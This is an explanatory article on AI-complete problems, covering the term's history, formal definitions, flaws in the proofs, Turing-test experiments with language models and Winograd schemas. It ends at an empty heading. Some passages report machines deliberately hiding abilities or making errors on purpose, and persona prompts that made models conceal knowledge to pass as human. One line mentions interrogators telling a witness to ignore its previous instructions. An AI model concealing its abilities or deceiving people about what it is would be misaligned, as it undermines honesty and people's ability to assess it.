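# AI-complete problems as tests for artificial general intelligence

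## What it means to call a task AI-complete

In artificial intelligence (AI), a task is AI-complete if a machine would need general intelligence to do it as well as a human. Building a machine that could do the task would then amount to solving the whole of AI. People who call a task AI-complete are expressing a belief about its difficulty, and they seldom offer a proof. Researchers have applied the label to conversation, language understanding, vision, and many narrower tasks, including machine translation, which language models now do routinely. "AI-hard" is commonly used as a synonym.

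### The analogy with NP-completeness

The term "AI-complete" comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. One such problem is deciding whether a group of 100 people contains 20 who all know one another, given a list of who knows whom. Checking a proposed set of 20 means looking up 190 pairs, but finding one by trial and error could mean checking more than 10<sup>20</sup> sets. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. "Quick" means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size (polynomial time).

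A program that answers the first question can also determine whether the list contains 20 people who are all strangers to one another. Flipping every entry turns acquaintances into strangers and strangers into acquaintances, and the program can then run on the result. For example, in a group of five, the only pairs who know each other might be Ann and Bo, Bo and Cal, Cal and Dee, and Dee and Eve. In the flipped list, Ann, Cal and Eve all know one another, so in the original they are three mutual strangers. For 100 people, the flip changes 4,950 pairs, which is trivial for a computer. A reduction is a quick procedure like this one that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B, so that a program that solves B can also be used to solve A.

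A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. Both questions about the list are NP-complete, as are hundreds of problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Richard Karp started the collection in 1972 with a paper that covered 21 of them. A fast method for any one would provably give a fast method for all. Most specialists believe that no fast method exists, but this is still a conjecture.

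AI-completeness applies the idea of NP-completeness to "the problems of AI", describing a family of tasks so connected that solving one solves the rest. The analogy lacks the formal basis of the original. NP and reduction have exact definitions, but "the problems of AI" had none when the term came into use, and nobody had written down a procedure for turning, say, a problem in vision into a problem in translation.

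### From Montalvo to the Jargon File

The usual account credits the term to Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who worked on getting computers to understand diagrams and published a memo on the subject through the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1983. The credit goes back to a footnote in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, where Mallery (1988) wrote that Montalvo coined the term, gave the analogy with NP-completeness, and explained that an AI-complete problem is equivalent in difficulty to the central problem of AI, "making computers as intelligent as people". The footnote cites no paper by Montalvo, so the attribution rests on Mallery's word, though Mallery worked at the same laboratory and was well placed to know.

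John Mallery was a political scientist who wanted computers to help analyze political texts. The programs then in use counted words, so they could show that a speaker often mentioned a value, but not whether the speaker was for or against it. To find that out, a program has to work out what each sentence asserts and which phrases refer to the same thing. Mallery called the understanding of natural-language text by computers AI-complete and concluded that a full solution "may be quite distant". But he went on to report that a system named RELATUS had already analyzed more than a hundred pages of statements by people playing the prisoner's dilemma (a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray), as long as the English was literal and explicit. So even in this early use, the term distinguished the full problem, which was far from solved, from restricted versions on which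 progress was possible.

Erik Mueller's doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Daydreaming and Computation*, is slightly older, dated March 1987. Mueller called daydreaming "but one more" AI-complete problem, and added that a solution to any one problem in AI would lead to solutions to all the others. The phrasing suggests that Mueller expected readers to know the idea already, and people probably used the term in conversation for some time before it appeared in print.

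The term reached a wider public through the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang edited by Eric Raymond. Version 2.8.1, of March 22, 1991, has an entry for it. The January 3 version, Jargon File (1991), does not, so the editors must have added it in the eleven weeks between. They traced the term to MIT and Stanford and defined an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "presupposes" a solution to the "strong AI problem", meaning the creation of human-level intelligence. They also described such a problem as "just too hard". Philosophers often use "strong AI" differently, for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind.

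The entry's two examples are building a system that can see as well as a human and building one that can understand and speak a natural language as well as a human. According to the entry, all attempts up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the problems seemed to require, although both might look like modules an engineer could build separately. The Jargon File's *AI-complete* entry had almost the same wording in 2003, with the year changed, so the argument still rested on the failure of every attempt to date.

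### Which tasks have carried the label

In 1992 Stuart Shapiro, the editor of the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, called four whole areas of the field AI-complete. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes his reasons in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012). Shapiro included natural language understanding because it takes encyclopedic knowledge, and vision because interpreting an image, in a broad enough sense, may take general intelligence. He included problem solving and search because any area of AI consists of problems to be solved, which is true but makes this area AI-complete simply by defining it to include all of AI. The fourth area, knowledge representation and reasoning, involves storing facts in a form that a program can use and deriving new facts from them. Shapiro thought the two together were necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

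Later authors used the term more freely. Yampolskiy collected a mixed set of candidates from about two decades of papers. They include commonsense planning, speech understanding, machine translation, and judging a Turing test (deciding from a typed conversation whether the other party is a human or a machine). Another is word-sense disambiguation, such as deciding whether "bank" in a sentence means a lender or the side of a river. The list also includes dreaming, ubiquitous computing, and managing changes to biomedical ontologies, the structured vocabularies that medical databases rely on. Yampolskiy lists foreign policy too, citing Mallery, but Mallery attached the footnote to a sentence about computers reading text. Others have since added reviewing scientific articles, driving, and Bongard problems, visual puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that separates two sets of pictures.

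The problems called AI-complete seem unlikely to all belong together. The term had become a way of saying that a problem was deep, and researchers in neighboring fields made their own versions, such as "biometric-complete". *AI-Complete*, an entry by Alex_Altair and Costanza R on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, says that people mostly use the term to describe qualitatively how difficult a problem is.

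Engineers acted on the belief that some jobs needed a human mind by building systems that included people. In those years, the practical test of AI-completeness was whether one still had to hire somebody to do the task. Yampolskiy gives several examples. Amazon's Mechanical Turk pays people to do small tasks that programs supposedly cannot do. Distributed Proofreaders has volunteers correct software's mistakes in scanned books. Cyphermint, a check-cashing company, had workers compare a snapshot of the customer with a photograph taken at enrollment.

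### General intelligence and the two claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Most definitions agree on this much but differ on the details. "Humans" may mean the average adult or the best specialist in each field. The tasks may be only those that people get paid for, or any mental task a person can do. Some definitions also require that the system be able to learn new tasks, however many skills it already has. These differences matter now that some people hold that AGI already exists, but the difficulty of defining intelligence is old. Mallery noted in 1988 that AI had no generally accepted definition of intelligence, and that many of the field's major figures refused to offer one.

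Calling a task AI-complete means claiming both that no system could do it without general intelligence and that a system that does it could also do every other cognitive task. Among the early sources, the Jargon File makes the first claim with the word "presupposes", and Mueller makes the second by remarking that solving one problem would solve all the others. Mallery's word "equivalent" covers both claims, as does Alex_Altair and Costanza R's definition, which says that solving an AI-complete problem is equivalent to creating AGI.

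If general intelligence is the ability to do all cognitive tasks, the requirement claim entails the other claim. But people who use the label often take general intelligence to be a common stock of knowledge and reasoning that all the tasks draw on. In that case, the requirement claim can be true while the other is false. For example, a device that takes in scientific papers and lights a green lamp for the good ones and a red lamp for the bad might need everything a learned human knows to judge them well, yet nobody could get it to translate a poem. One can reply that the device contains the necessary knowledge and that an engineer could connect it to a different output. That may be right, but it is a guess about how the device works inside, and a reduction in complexity theory relies only on the solver's inputs and outputs.

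Yampolskiy argues that chess is not AI-complete because a starting position on a standard board can hold too little information to encode an arbitrary question. This would be true even if playing chess well required general intelligence, as many people once supposed. Conversely, a table that stored a good answer to every possible question could do any task that can be put in words without doing anything that deserves to be called reasoning. Such a table would be far too large to exist in practice, but in principle it would have the breadth without the kind of intelligence that AI-complete tasks are said to require.

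The two claims also require different evidence. A narrow program that did the task as well as people do, but could do little else, would count against both, since it would have neither the breadth nor, presumably, the common stock of knowledge. Failed attempts at the task are weaker evidence and bear on only one of the claims. Decades of trouble with vision gave some reason to think that seeing takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, but no reason to think that a machine that could see could also prove theorems or comfort a friend. To support that claim, one would need either a reduction or a seeing machine to test on the other tasks.

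### Tasks and benchmarks

Testing a machine on a task like "see as well as a human" is also difficult because the task is open-ended. There is no complete list of the things a person might look at or the questions someone might ask about them. Researchers instead use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The benchmark is only a sample of the task, and its designers choose the items, the form of the answers and what counts as correct.

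The choice of test questions can change the problem being tested. In 2011 IBM's question-answering program Watson performed remarkably well against human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, where each clue stands alone. Yampolskiy accepted that machines could already handle stand-alone questions, but he kept the label "AI-complete" for question answering in which a question may depend on what came before, as in a conversation. A quiz with stand-alone clues doesn't test that ability, however many clues it has.

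An argument that a high score demonstrates general intelligence must first show that the system can do the task, and then that doing the task requires general intelligence. AI-completeness concerns only the second step. The first depends on what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Suppose a benchmark for word-sense disambiguation has 1,000 sentences containing "bank", and the word means a lender in 900 of them. A program that always answers "lender" scores 90 percent. Balancing the two senses would remove that shortcut but not subtler ones, such as answering "river" whenever "water" is nearby. A system that learns from large amounts of data may also find shortcuts that the designers never thought of.

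A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. With the "bank" sentences, this might happen at 98 percent if the people who wrote the answer key disagreed about the remaining 20. Saturation may mean that machines can now do the task, that the sample was too easy, or that the items were in the systems' training data. Finding out which requires testing the systems on new items from the same task, preferably of kinds the first sample left out, to see whether they still score as well.

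## The Turing test and the attempts at a formal definition

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and must decide which is the person. Both witnesses try to seem human, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

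The interrogator may raise any subject, so a machine must be ready for all of them. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* suggests reading the test as a claim that passing it is AI-complete, though the term did not exist in Turing's day. According to Gonçalves's *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing was content with chess, rather than language, as a testing ground until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that chess was too rule-bound.

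A theory like that of NP-completeness needs a defined class of problems and a way of reducing one problem to another. Turing defined neither, and between 2003 and 2012 computer scientists made four attempts to do so.

### Three early formalizations

The first attempt at a formal definition came from computer security. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues wanted tests that people could pass and programs could not, so they needed to state exactly what such a test relied on. *CAPTCHA* (2003) defined an AI problem as a triple (*S*, *D*, *f*), where *S* is a set of instances, *D* is a probability distribution over them, and *f* gives the correct answer to each. Some fraction of humans must be able to answer a random instance correctly with probability above a threshold δ. A program solves the problem if it answers a random instance correctly with probability at least δ and never runs longer than a time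 limit τ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.

Suppose *S* contains images of distorted words, δ is 0.9 and τ is one second. A program that reads 95 percent of the words in half a second solves the problem. A program that reads only 85 percent in that time, or takes a minute to read 95 percent, leaves the problem hard.

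Whether a problem is hard in this sense depends on the date and on professional opinion. Von Ahn and colleagues defended this dependence by pointing to cryptography, where people relied on codes because specialists agreed that nobody could factor 1024-bit numbers. They conceded that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually.

Von Ahn and colleagues' definition does not involve general intelligence. Each of their reductions connects one security test to one AI problem, so a program that passes the test can be used to solve that problem. Nothing connects the AI problems to one another, so a problem could be (δ, τ)-hard and have no bearing on the rest of AI. Von Ahn and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and wrote that their definition "should not be inspected with a philosophical eye".

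*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) adds a person to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The resulting human-assisted Turing machine can pass a question to a human and continue with the answer. The human acts as an oracle, which is the term in complexity theory for a component that supplies answers on request. In the simplest version, the human answers any yes-or-no question from a given set of problems in a single step. Yampolskiy describes three refinements, which account for how long the person needs for each problem, how likely the answer is to be right, and how much better people do when someone pays them.

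This model expresses the complexity of a computation as a pair, with the human's effort first and the machine's second. *AI-Completeness* (Šekrst, 2020) gives the example of a Turing test with *n* sentences of conversation. If the human oracle remembers the earlier sentences, the complexity is ⟨O(*n*), O(*n*)⟩, meaning that both efforts grow at most in proportion to *n*. If the oracle forgets them, the machine has to resend the whole conversation each time. It then sends 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 sentences for a ten-sentence conversation and 5,050 for a hundred-sentence one, so its effort rises to O(*n*²). If the model also counts reading time, the human's effort rises to O(*n*²) too.

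Shahaf and Amir hoped to make progress in AI measurable as a whole, not just problem by problem. A program that takes over some of the human's work lowers the count of human effort. Such counts proved useful for analyzing systems that include people, and Crouser, Hescott and Chang later used their own model to compare several of these systems in *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (2014). But this measure does not show what kind of ability the human contributed, since reading a smudged word and judging a poem each count as one question.

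The third attempt based its definition directly on general intelligence. In *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*, Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010) started from the impression that difficult problems such as translation share some kind of hardness. In Yampolskiy's summary, they sorted problems into three groups: AGI-bound problems, which require human-level intelligence; AGI-hard problems, which are at least as hard as any AGI-bound problem; and the remaining problems, which are of no interest to AGI researchers. This matches the informal use of "AI-complete" well. However, to place a problem in the AGI-bound group, one must already know that it requires human-level intelligence, which is usually the point in dispute.

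### Yampolskiy's definitions and proof

Yampolskiy kept the human oracle but also required, as NP-completeness does and the earlier schemes did not, that every problem in the class reduce to each complete problem. His oracle is a function that maps one string of characters to another. One version, HumanBest, has the abilities of every human mind, including fluency in every living language and expertise in every specialty. Another, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds.

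An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve. A problem *C* is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every other AI problem into *C*. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not humans can solve it. A problem is AI-easy if a program could solve it in polynomial time with an oracle for some AI problem.

The proof that the Turing test is AI-complete has two steps. The first shows that the test is an AI problem, which follows almost immediately because a machine passes by performing like a human, and a human oracle does so by definition. The second shows that every AI problem reduces to the test. Each problem has an input string and an output string, so the reduction gives the witness the input as a question and takes the reply as the output. Copying the question takes time proportional to its length,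 so the reduction takes polynomial time.

For example, let the problem be to name the capital letter in a tiny black-and-white picture, given as 25 digits:

11111 00100 00100 00100 00100

The reduction puts a fixed sentence in front of the digits: "This is a picture, five digits to a row, with 1 for black; which capital letter does it show?" It sends the message to the witness. A witness who writes the digits out in five rows will see a bar across the top with a stem below its middle and reply "T", which the reduction returns as the answer to the original problem. The same sentence works for all 33,554,432 possible inputs, and the program that adds it needs no knowledge of letters. A text-only test can therefore include at least some vision problems.

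Nobody could read a photograph encoded as a string of millions of digits, so Yampolskiy allows the human oracle to use a computer that displays such a string as a picture or plays it as a video. The computer may only convert formats, because a person with unrestricted use of a computer could solve problems that an unaided human cannot.

Once Yampolskiy had one AI-complete problem, the Turing test, he could prove that others were AI-complete by reducing the Turing test to them. He next did this for question answering. A program could turn each of the interrogator's remarks into a question for a perfect question-answering system and send back the answer. A system that could answer only stand-alone questions, like those on *Jeopardy!*, would not be enough.

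Question answering reduces in turn to speech understanding. Text-to-speech software reads each question aloud, and the speech system answers it. Shahaf and Amir had already used the same conversion to connect text understanding with speech understanding. The reduction works only if "speech understanding" includes replying sensibly to what was said, because a system that only transcribes speech would return the original written question.

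### Programming as an AI-hard task

Yampolskiy's example of an AI-hard problem is programming, which he defines as turning a description in ordinary language into code that meets all the requirements, including unstated ones. A student assigned to write a tic-tac-toe game knows without being told that the computer should not take an hour over each move. The Turing test reduces to programming because each of the interrogator's remarks can be turned into a request for a program that responds as an average human would. Programming is not AI-complete under the definitions because it includes assignments that humans cannot carry out.

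His example of such an assignment was "Write a program to pass Turing Test", but the experiments below show that it is no longer a good one. An example that still works is to write a program that determines, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

In 2012 no program could do this kind of work outside narrow domains. The evaluation organization METR tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. METR measured it at about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model that succeeds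 half the time does not solve programming in Yampolskiy's sense, which covers every possible assignment. But people who called programming AI-hard usually meant that machines could not do ordinary professional work, and machines can now do much of it.

### Problems with the proof

The proof relies on the witness answering the question. Suppose the problem is to translate a sentence from Hungarian. HumanBest can do that, so translation is an AI problem. An average English speaker would reply, "Sorry, I don't speak Hungarian." A machine that imitates this person would give the same reply and pass the test without translating the sentence.

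Turing expected machines to conceal some of their abilities. One objection to his test was that perfect arithmetic would give a machine away, and he replied that the machine would make mistakes on purpose (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*). The same paper describes Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that convinced 33 percent of the judges that it was human. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English, which gave it an excuse for not knowing things.

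Requiring the machine to match HumanBest would repair the proof. But no actual person would pass such a test, and a witness who was a surgeon, a number theorist and a native speaker of Hungarian would seem like a machine to most interrogators. Using HumanAverage throughout would also repair the proof, but passing the test would then guarantee only the abilities of an average person, who cannot translate Hungarian or prove new theorems.

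Another difficulty is that complexity theory describes how running time grows as inputs lengthen without limit, whereas human inputs are limited in length. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would read about 7 billion words. A finite table can hold the answers for all inputs below a fixed length, and looking up an answer takes at most a fixed amount of time. Every problem restricted to such inputs can therefore be solved in polynomial time, however large the table is.

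Von Ahn and colleagues avoid this trouble by using a fixed time limit, and they note that their AI problems "do not deal with asymptotics". Shahaf and Amir's model partly handles it, since a machine can divide a long book into pages and ask a person about each one. Defenders of Yampolskiy's version could imagine a human with unlimited time and memory, just as complexity theorists imagine computers with unlimited memory. That idealization is reasonable, but it makes it unclear which problems such a person could solve, and the set of AI problems depends on that.

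The requirement that reductions run in polynomial time creates a more damaging problem. The argument here is reasoned from the definitions, not taken from the literature. Suppose a computer could simulate human problem-solving in polynomial time, and consider the problem of deciding whether a string of digits contains a 7. Anyone can do this, so it is an AI problem. The string "7" is a yes-instance, and "1" is a no-instance.

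Any other yes-or-no problem that people can solve, such as whether a poem is sad, can be reduced to finding a 7. The reduction runs the simulated human on the poem and outputs "7" if the verdict is yes and "1" if it is no. The output contains a 7 exactly when the poem is sad, and the procedure takes polynomial time. Finding a 7 therefore satisfies the condition for AI-completeness, at least among yes-or-no problems. So does every other yes-or-no problem that people can solve, as long as its answer is not always the same. This is because the reduction solves the original problem itself and uses the target problem only to report the answer.

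Yampolskiy's proof refers to Turing reductions, in which a program may call a solver for the target problem any number of times. The collapse is complete under these reductions because the program doesn't have to call the solver at all. Problems with longer answers, and even problems whose answer is always the same, become AI-complete too.

The argument depends on the assumption about simulation. Regan, in *Human-Computer Complementarity*, observes that Turing stated his claims about machines and human thought without regard to complexity, so the claim that a machine could emulate human decision-making does not imply that it could do so efficiently. The stronger assumption, that it could do so efficiently, is still plausible. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the brain performs at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. If that is right, simulating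 *t* seconds of thought takes at most about 10<sup>17</sup> × *t* operations, a very large but constant multiple of *t*. Anyone who expects computers to reach human-level intelligence at a practical speed already accepts something close to this assumption.

NP-completeness would collapse in a similar way if a polynomial-time program could solve NP-complete problems, because nearly every problem in NP would then be NP-complete. Most specialists believe that no such program exists. The corresponding belief about AI would be that efficient AI is impossible, and few people who use the term "AI-complete" believe that.

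### What remains of the formalism

Much of the proof still holds if reductions may only change the format of a problem. Yampolskiy already limits the computer inside the human oracle to format changes, and the conversions he uses, such as adding a sentence or reading a text aloud, are also format changes. If a reduction may only copy the input into a fixed template, finding a 7 is no longer AI-complete. The picture of the letter contains only the digits 0 and 1, so the template alone determines whether the message contains a 7, and the answer would be the same for every picture.

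Under this restriction, a Turing test against HumanBest is still AI-complete, because the interrogator can ask any question that fits into text. This result explains why conversation meets Yampolskiy's criterion and chess does not. It also gives people who call a problem AI-complete the definite task of writing a template that would turn an arbitrary question into an instance of their problem. Yampolskiy left that task to others for most of the candidates on his list.

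Another objection, from Šekrst, is that solving an AI-complete problem by computation would count as weak AI, and whether the machine understood anything would remain open to philosophical interpretation. The argument draws on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a program that answers questions in Chinese well enough to pass the Turing test. Searle argued that manipulating symbols by rule is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are. On this view, even a fast and perfect solution to an AI-complete problem need not amount to general intelligence.

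How much this matters depends on what AGI means. If it means performing all cognitive tasks as well as people do, a machine that answered every question as well as HumanBest would meet most of that definition, regardless of its internal workings. If AGI requires understanding in Searle's sense, no definition based on inputs and outputs can capture it, and Šekrst is right that the formalism leaves the matter open. As Šekrst reports, Yampolskiy later proposed a separate class of "consciousness-complete" problems, in which the human oracle takes an input and produces no output except a new internal state.

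Šekrst also doubts that exact solutions are necessary. Without an exact method, people can find a route through a set of cities that is nearly as short as the shortest known, and neural networks similarly find solutions that are good enough. Von Ahn and colleagues' definition, the oldest of the four formalizations, already allows for this because a program has to be right only with probability δ. In that respect, it is the best suited of the four to testing machines.

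### Machines take the test

In practice, researchers run the Turing test with ordinary people and a time limit. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used a simplified version in which the interrogator talks to a single witness for five minutes. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for real humans and 22 percent for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

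The two-witness version is harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this version with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. Interrogators saw two chats side by side and had five minutes to decide which witness was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

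All the language models received the rules, recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Some also received the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used some slang and usually replied in fewer than five words. Software delayed each message to imitate the time a person would take to read, think and type. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

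| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Each game had one winner, so the human's win rate was 100 percent minus the machine's. When GPT-4.5 had the persona, interrogators recognized the real human only 27 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 percent, so both models passed when they had the persona. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50 percent in both groups. Random guessing would also produce a 50 percent win rate, but ELIZA's low scores show that most interrogators were not guessing.

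Turing's forecast sets a lower threshold, since an interrogator who is right 70 percent of the time still mistakes the machine for the human in 30 percent of games. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama reached it across both groups combined, though neither did among the undergraduates alone. The undergraduates may have had an advantage because they could ask their fellow students about campus life.

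The persona prompt is a real instance of the Hungarian example. It includes the lines "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to" and "You don't speak any other languages besides American English". GPT-4.5 knows a great deal and can translate, but under these instructions it had to hide both abilities. Hiding them was a good tactic, because interrogators who picked a witness as the human for not knowing something were among the most likely to be right. A machine that passes this way may well have the abilities that Yampolskiy's reduction needs, but the reduction can use only the machine's replies.

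The interrogators also tested little of what people can do. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent. They did best when they said something strange or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. The proof assumes an unlimited channel for questions, but the experiment used short chats between strangers. The median game had eight messages, each limited to 300 characters. The 25-digit letter would fit easily in one message, but a picture of 100 by 100 black and white dots would take 34.

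Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems and does not directly test intelligence. They still reject the idea that the models won through superficial tricks of style alone, because a machine has to seem more human than the real person it competes against. This argument is only partly convincing. Interrogators most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdict, and if they choose by style, a machine with the right style can beat a real person.

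Newer experiments have changed the language and the medium of the test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish, in a May 2026 study that 36 people completed. Each judge asked a person and a language model at least three questions. The study is small, but it suggests that the result does not depend on English.

Speech has been harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right 73 percent of the time overall and 84 percent for dialogues between a human and a machine. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45 percent, and the best reached 63 percent. Yampolskiy listed judging a Turing test as a likely AI-complete problem, and researchers are now building benchmarks for it. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's human interrogators to test models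 as judges.

Critics conclude little from language models passing the Turing test. *RogueAI* (2026) accepts that models routinely pass in casual settings but maintains that few researchers see this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. Fluent text used to be a rare sign of a thinking author, but it no longer is. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the judges in the experiments were strangers, were not recruited for their skill at exposing machines, and chatted by text for only minutes. It adds that experienced judges detect machines better, but the evidence is mixed, since Jones and Bergen's 2025 study found no effect of age, knowledge of language models or chatbot use that held in both groups. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer tests, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers.

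Gonçalves defends Turing by arguing that Turing meant the test as a thought experiment about what digital computers could learn to do, not as a contest for chatbots. He accepts that machines can now pass it, and he thinks that this taught people something about intelligence. Machines learned to use language from patterns in text, without handwritten rules, and before then few people would have denied that using language takes intelligence. Gonçalves sees the later dismissals as a case of the "AI effect", the habit of deciding that a task never required intelligence once a machine can do it.

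But Gonçalves also holds that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Turing warned in 1951 that arranging a machine's education to produce a result chosen in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". GPT-4.5 was built for general use, but Jones and Bergen chose its persona after testing five prompts and seven models to see which did best. Jones and Bergen see no important difference between abilities that come from the model and those that come from the prompt, since a developer could train the same behavior into the model. Under Gonçalves's condition, the games without the persona are better evidence, and in those games both GPT-4.5 and Llama lost to the undergraduates nearly three times out of four.

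## Understanding natural language

In a Turing test, an interrogator can use language to examine every other ability. Research on machine translation gave rise to a separate argument that understanding language itself requires general intelligence, because nobody can work out what ordinary sentences mean without knowing a great deal about the world.

### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel imagined a program that has to translate "The box was in the pen." The sentence comes from a story in which a boy has just found his lost toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator usually has to choose between two different words. Every reader immediately chooses the enclosure, knowing that a toy box is bigger than a writing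 pen and smaller than a playpen. Grammar and a dictionary are not enough to make this choice.

Bar-Hillel was attacking an idea of the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the work on machine translation. Weaver thought a program could determine the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this was true of intelligent readers, and that Weaver had assumed without justification that it was also true of computers. Neighboring words often help, but they can mislead. A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

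When Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The main difficulty was inferring facts rather than storing them. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, but nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

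He concluded that a translation service that promised human quality would have to employ a human editor as long as sentences like this occurred at all, even if they were rare and a whole scientific article might contain none. Bar-Hillel (1962) made the stronger claim that the quality of fully automatic translation would never approach that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

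Bar-Hillel argued that good translation requires general knowledge and the ability to reason with it. This was an early version of the claim that some tasks require general intelligence, made before anyone used the term "AI-complete". He did not say that a machine that translated well could do everything else too.

### Shapiro's argument

Shapiro argued for both claims in *Artificial Intelligence*, a later revision of the encyclopedia article that Yampolskiy quotes. His goal was a program that uses a language as competently as a native speaker. He reasoned that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, and that people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into language. He concluded that "a complete natural language system will also be a complete intelligent system".

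The first premise generalizes Bar-Hillel's example. The second, which extends the argument from language to every other ability, is weaker. A native speaker of English can read a sentence about organic chemistry aloud without understanding it, so speaking English like a native does not require knowing everything that English can express. People can also explain how to swim without being able to do it, so knowledge in words is not the same as skill. The argument works if a "complete" system understands everything anyone could say in the language and can act on it, but such a system would have general intelligence almost by definition.

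Shapiro also pointed out that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, so there can be none for programs either. Researchers who wanted to measure progress therefore had to choose a smaller task with right and wrong answers.

### Winograd schemas

One such task comes from a sentence in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentence pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as an alternative to the Turing test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers its history. Two of the paper's writers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped develop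 the challenge.

In the best-known schema, the sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," and the question is "What is too large?" The answer is the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" in both the sentence and the question changes the answer to the suitcase. To get both right, a reader needs to know that an object doesn't fit in a container when the object is too big or the container is too small.

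A program that lacks this knowledge and always picks the nearest noun will pick the suitcase both times, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". Any rule that uses only the words the two sentences share must give the same answer to both, so it will be wrong for one of them. Because the test presents one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, such a rule will be right half the time on average.

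The designers also tried to make sure that the word that changes did not reveal the answer by itself. They ruled out a pair in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. They also ruled out one in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast or so slow, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. They believed that without these shortcuts, a program would have to use knowledge about the world. The schemas drew on many kinds of knowledge, including how to unstack sacks, what a pillar hides from view, and how people feel about someone who paid for their education.

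Some researchers doubted this from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no progress on understanding. Ed Hovy, who worked on language processing, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.

### How machines beat the tests

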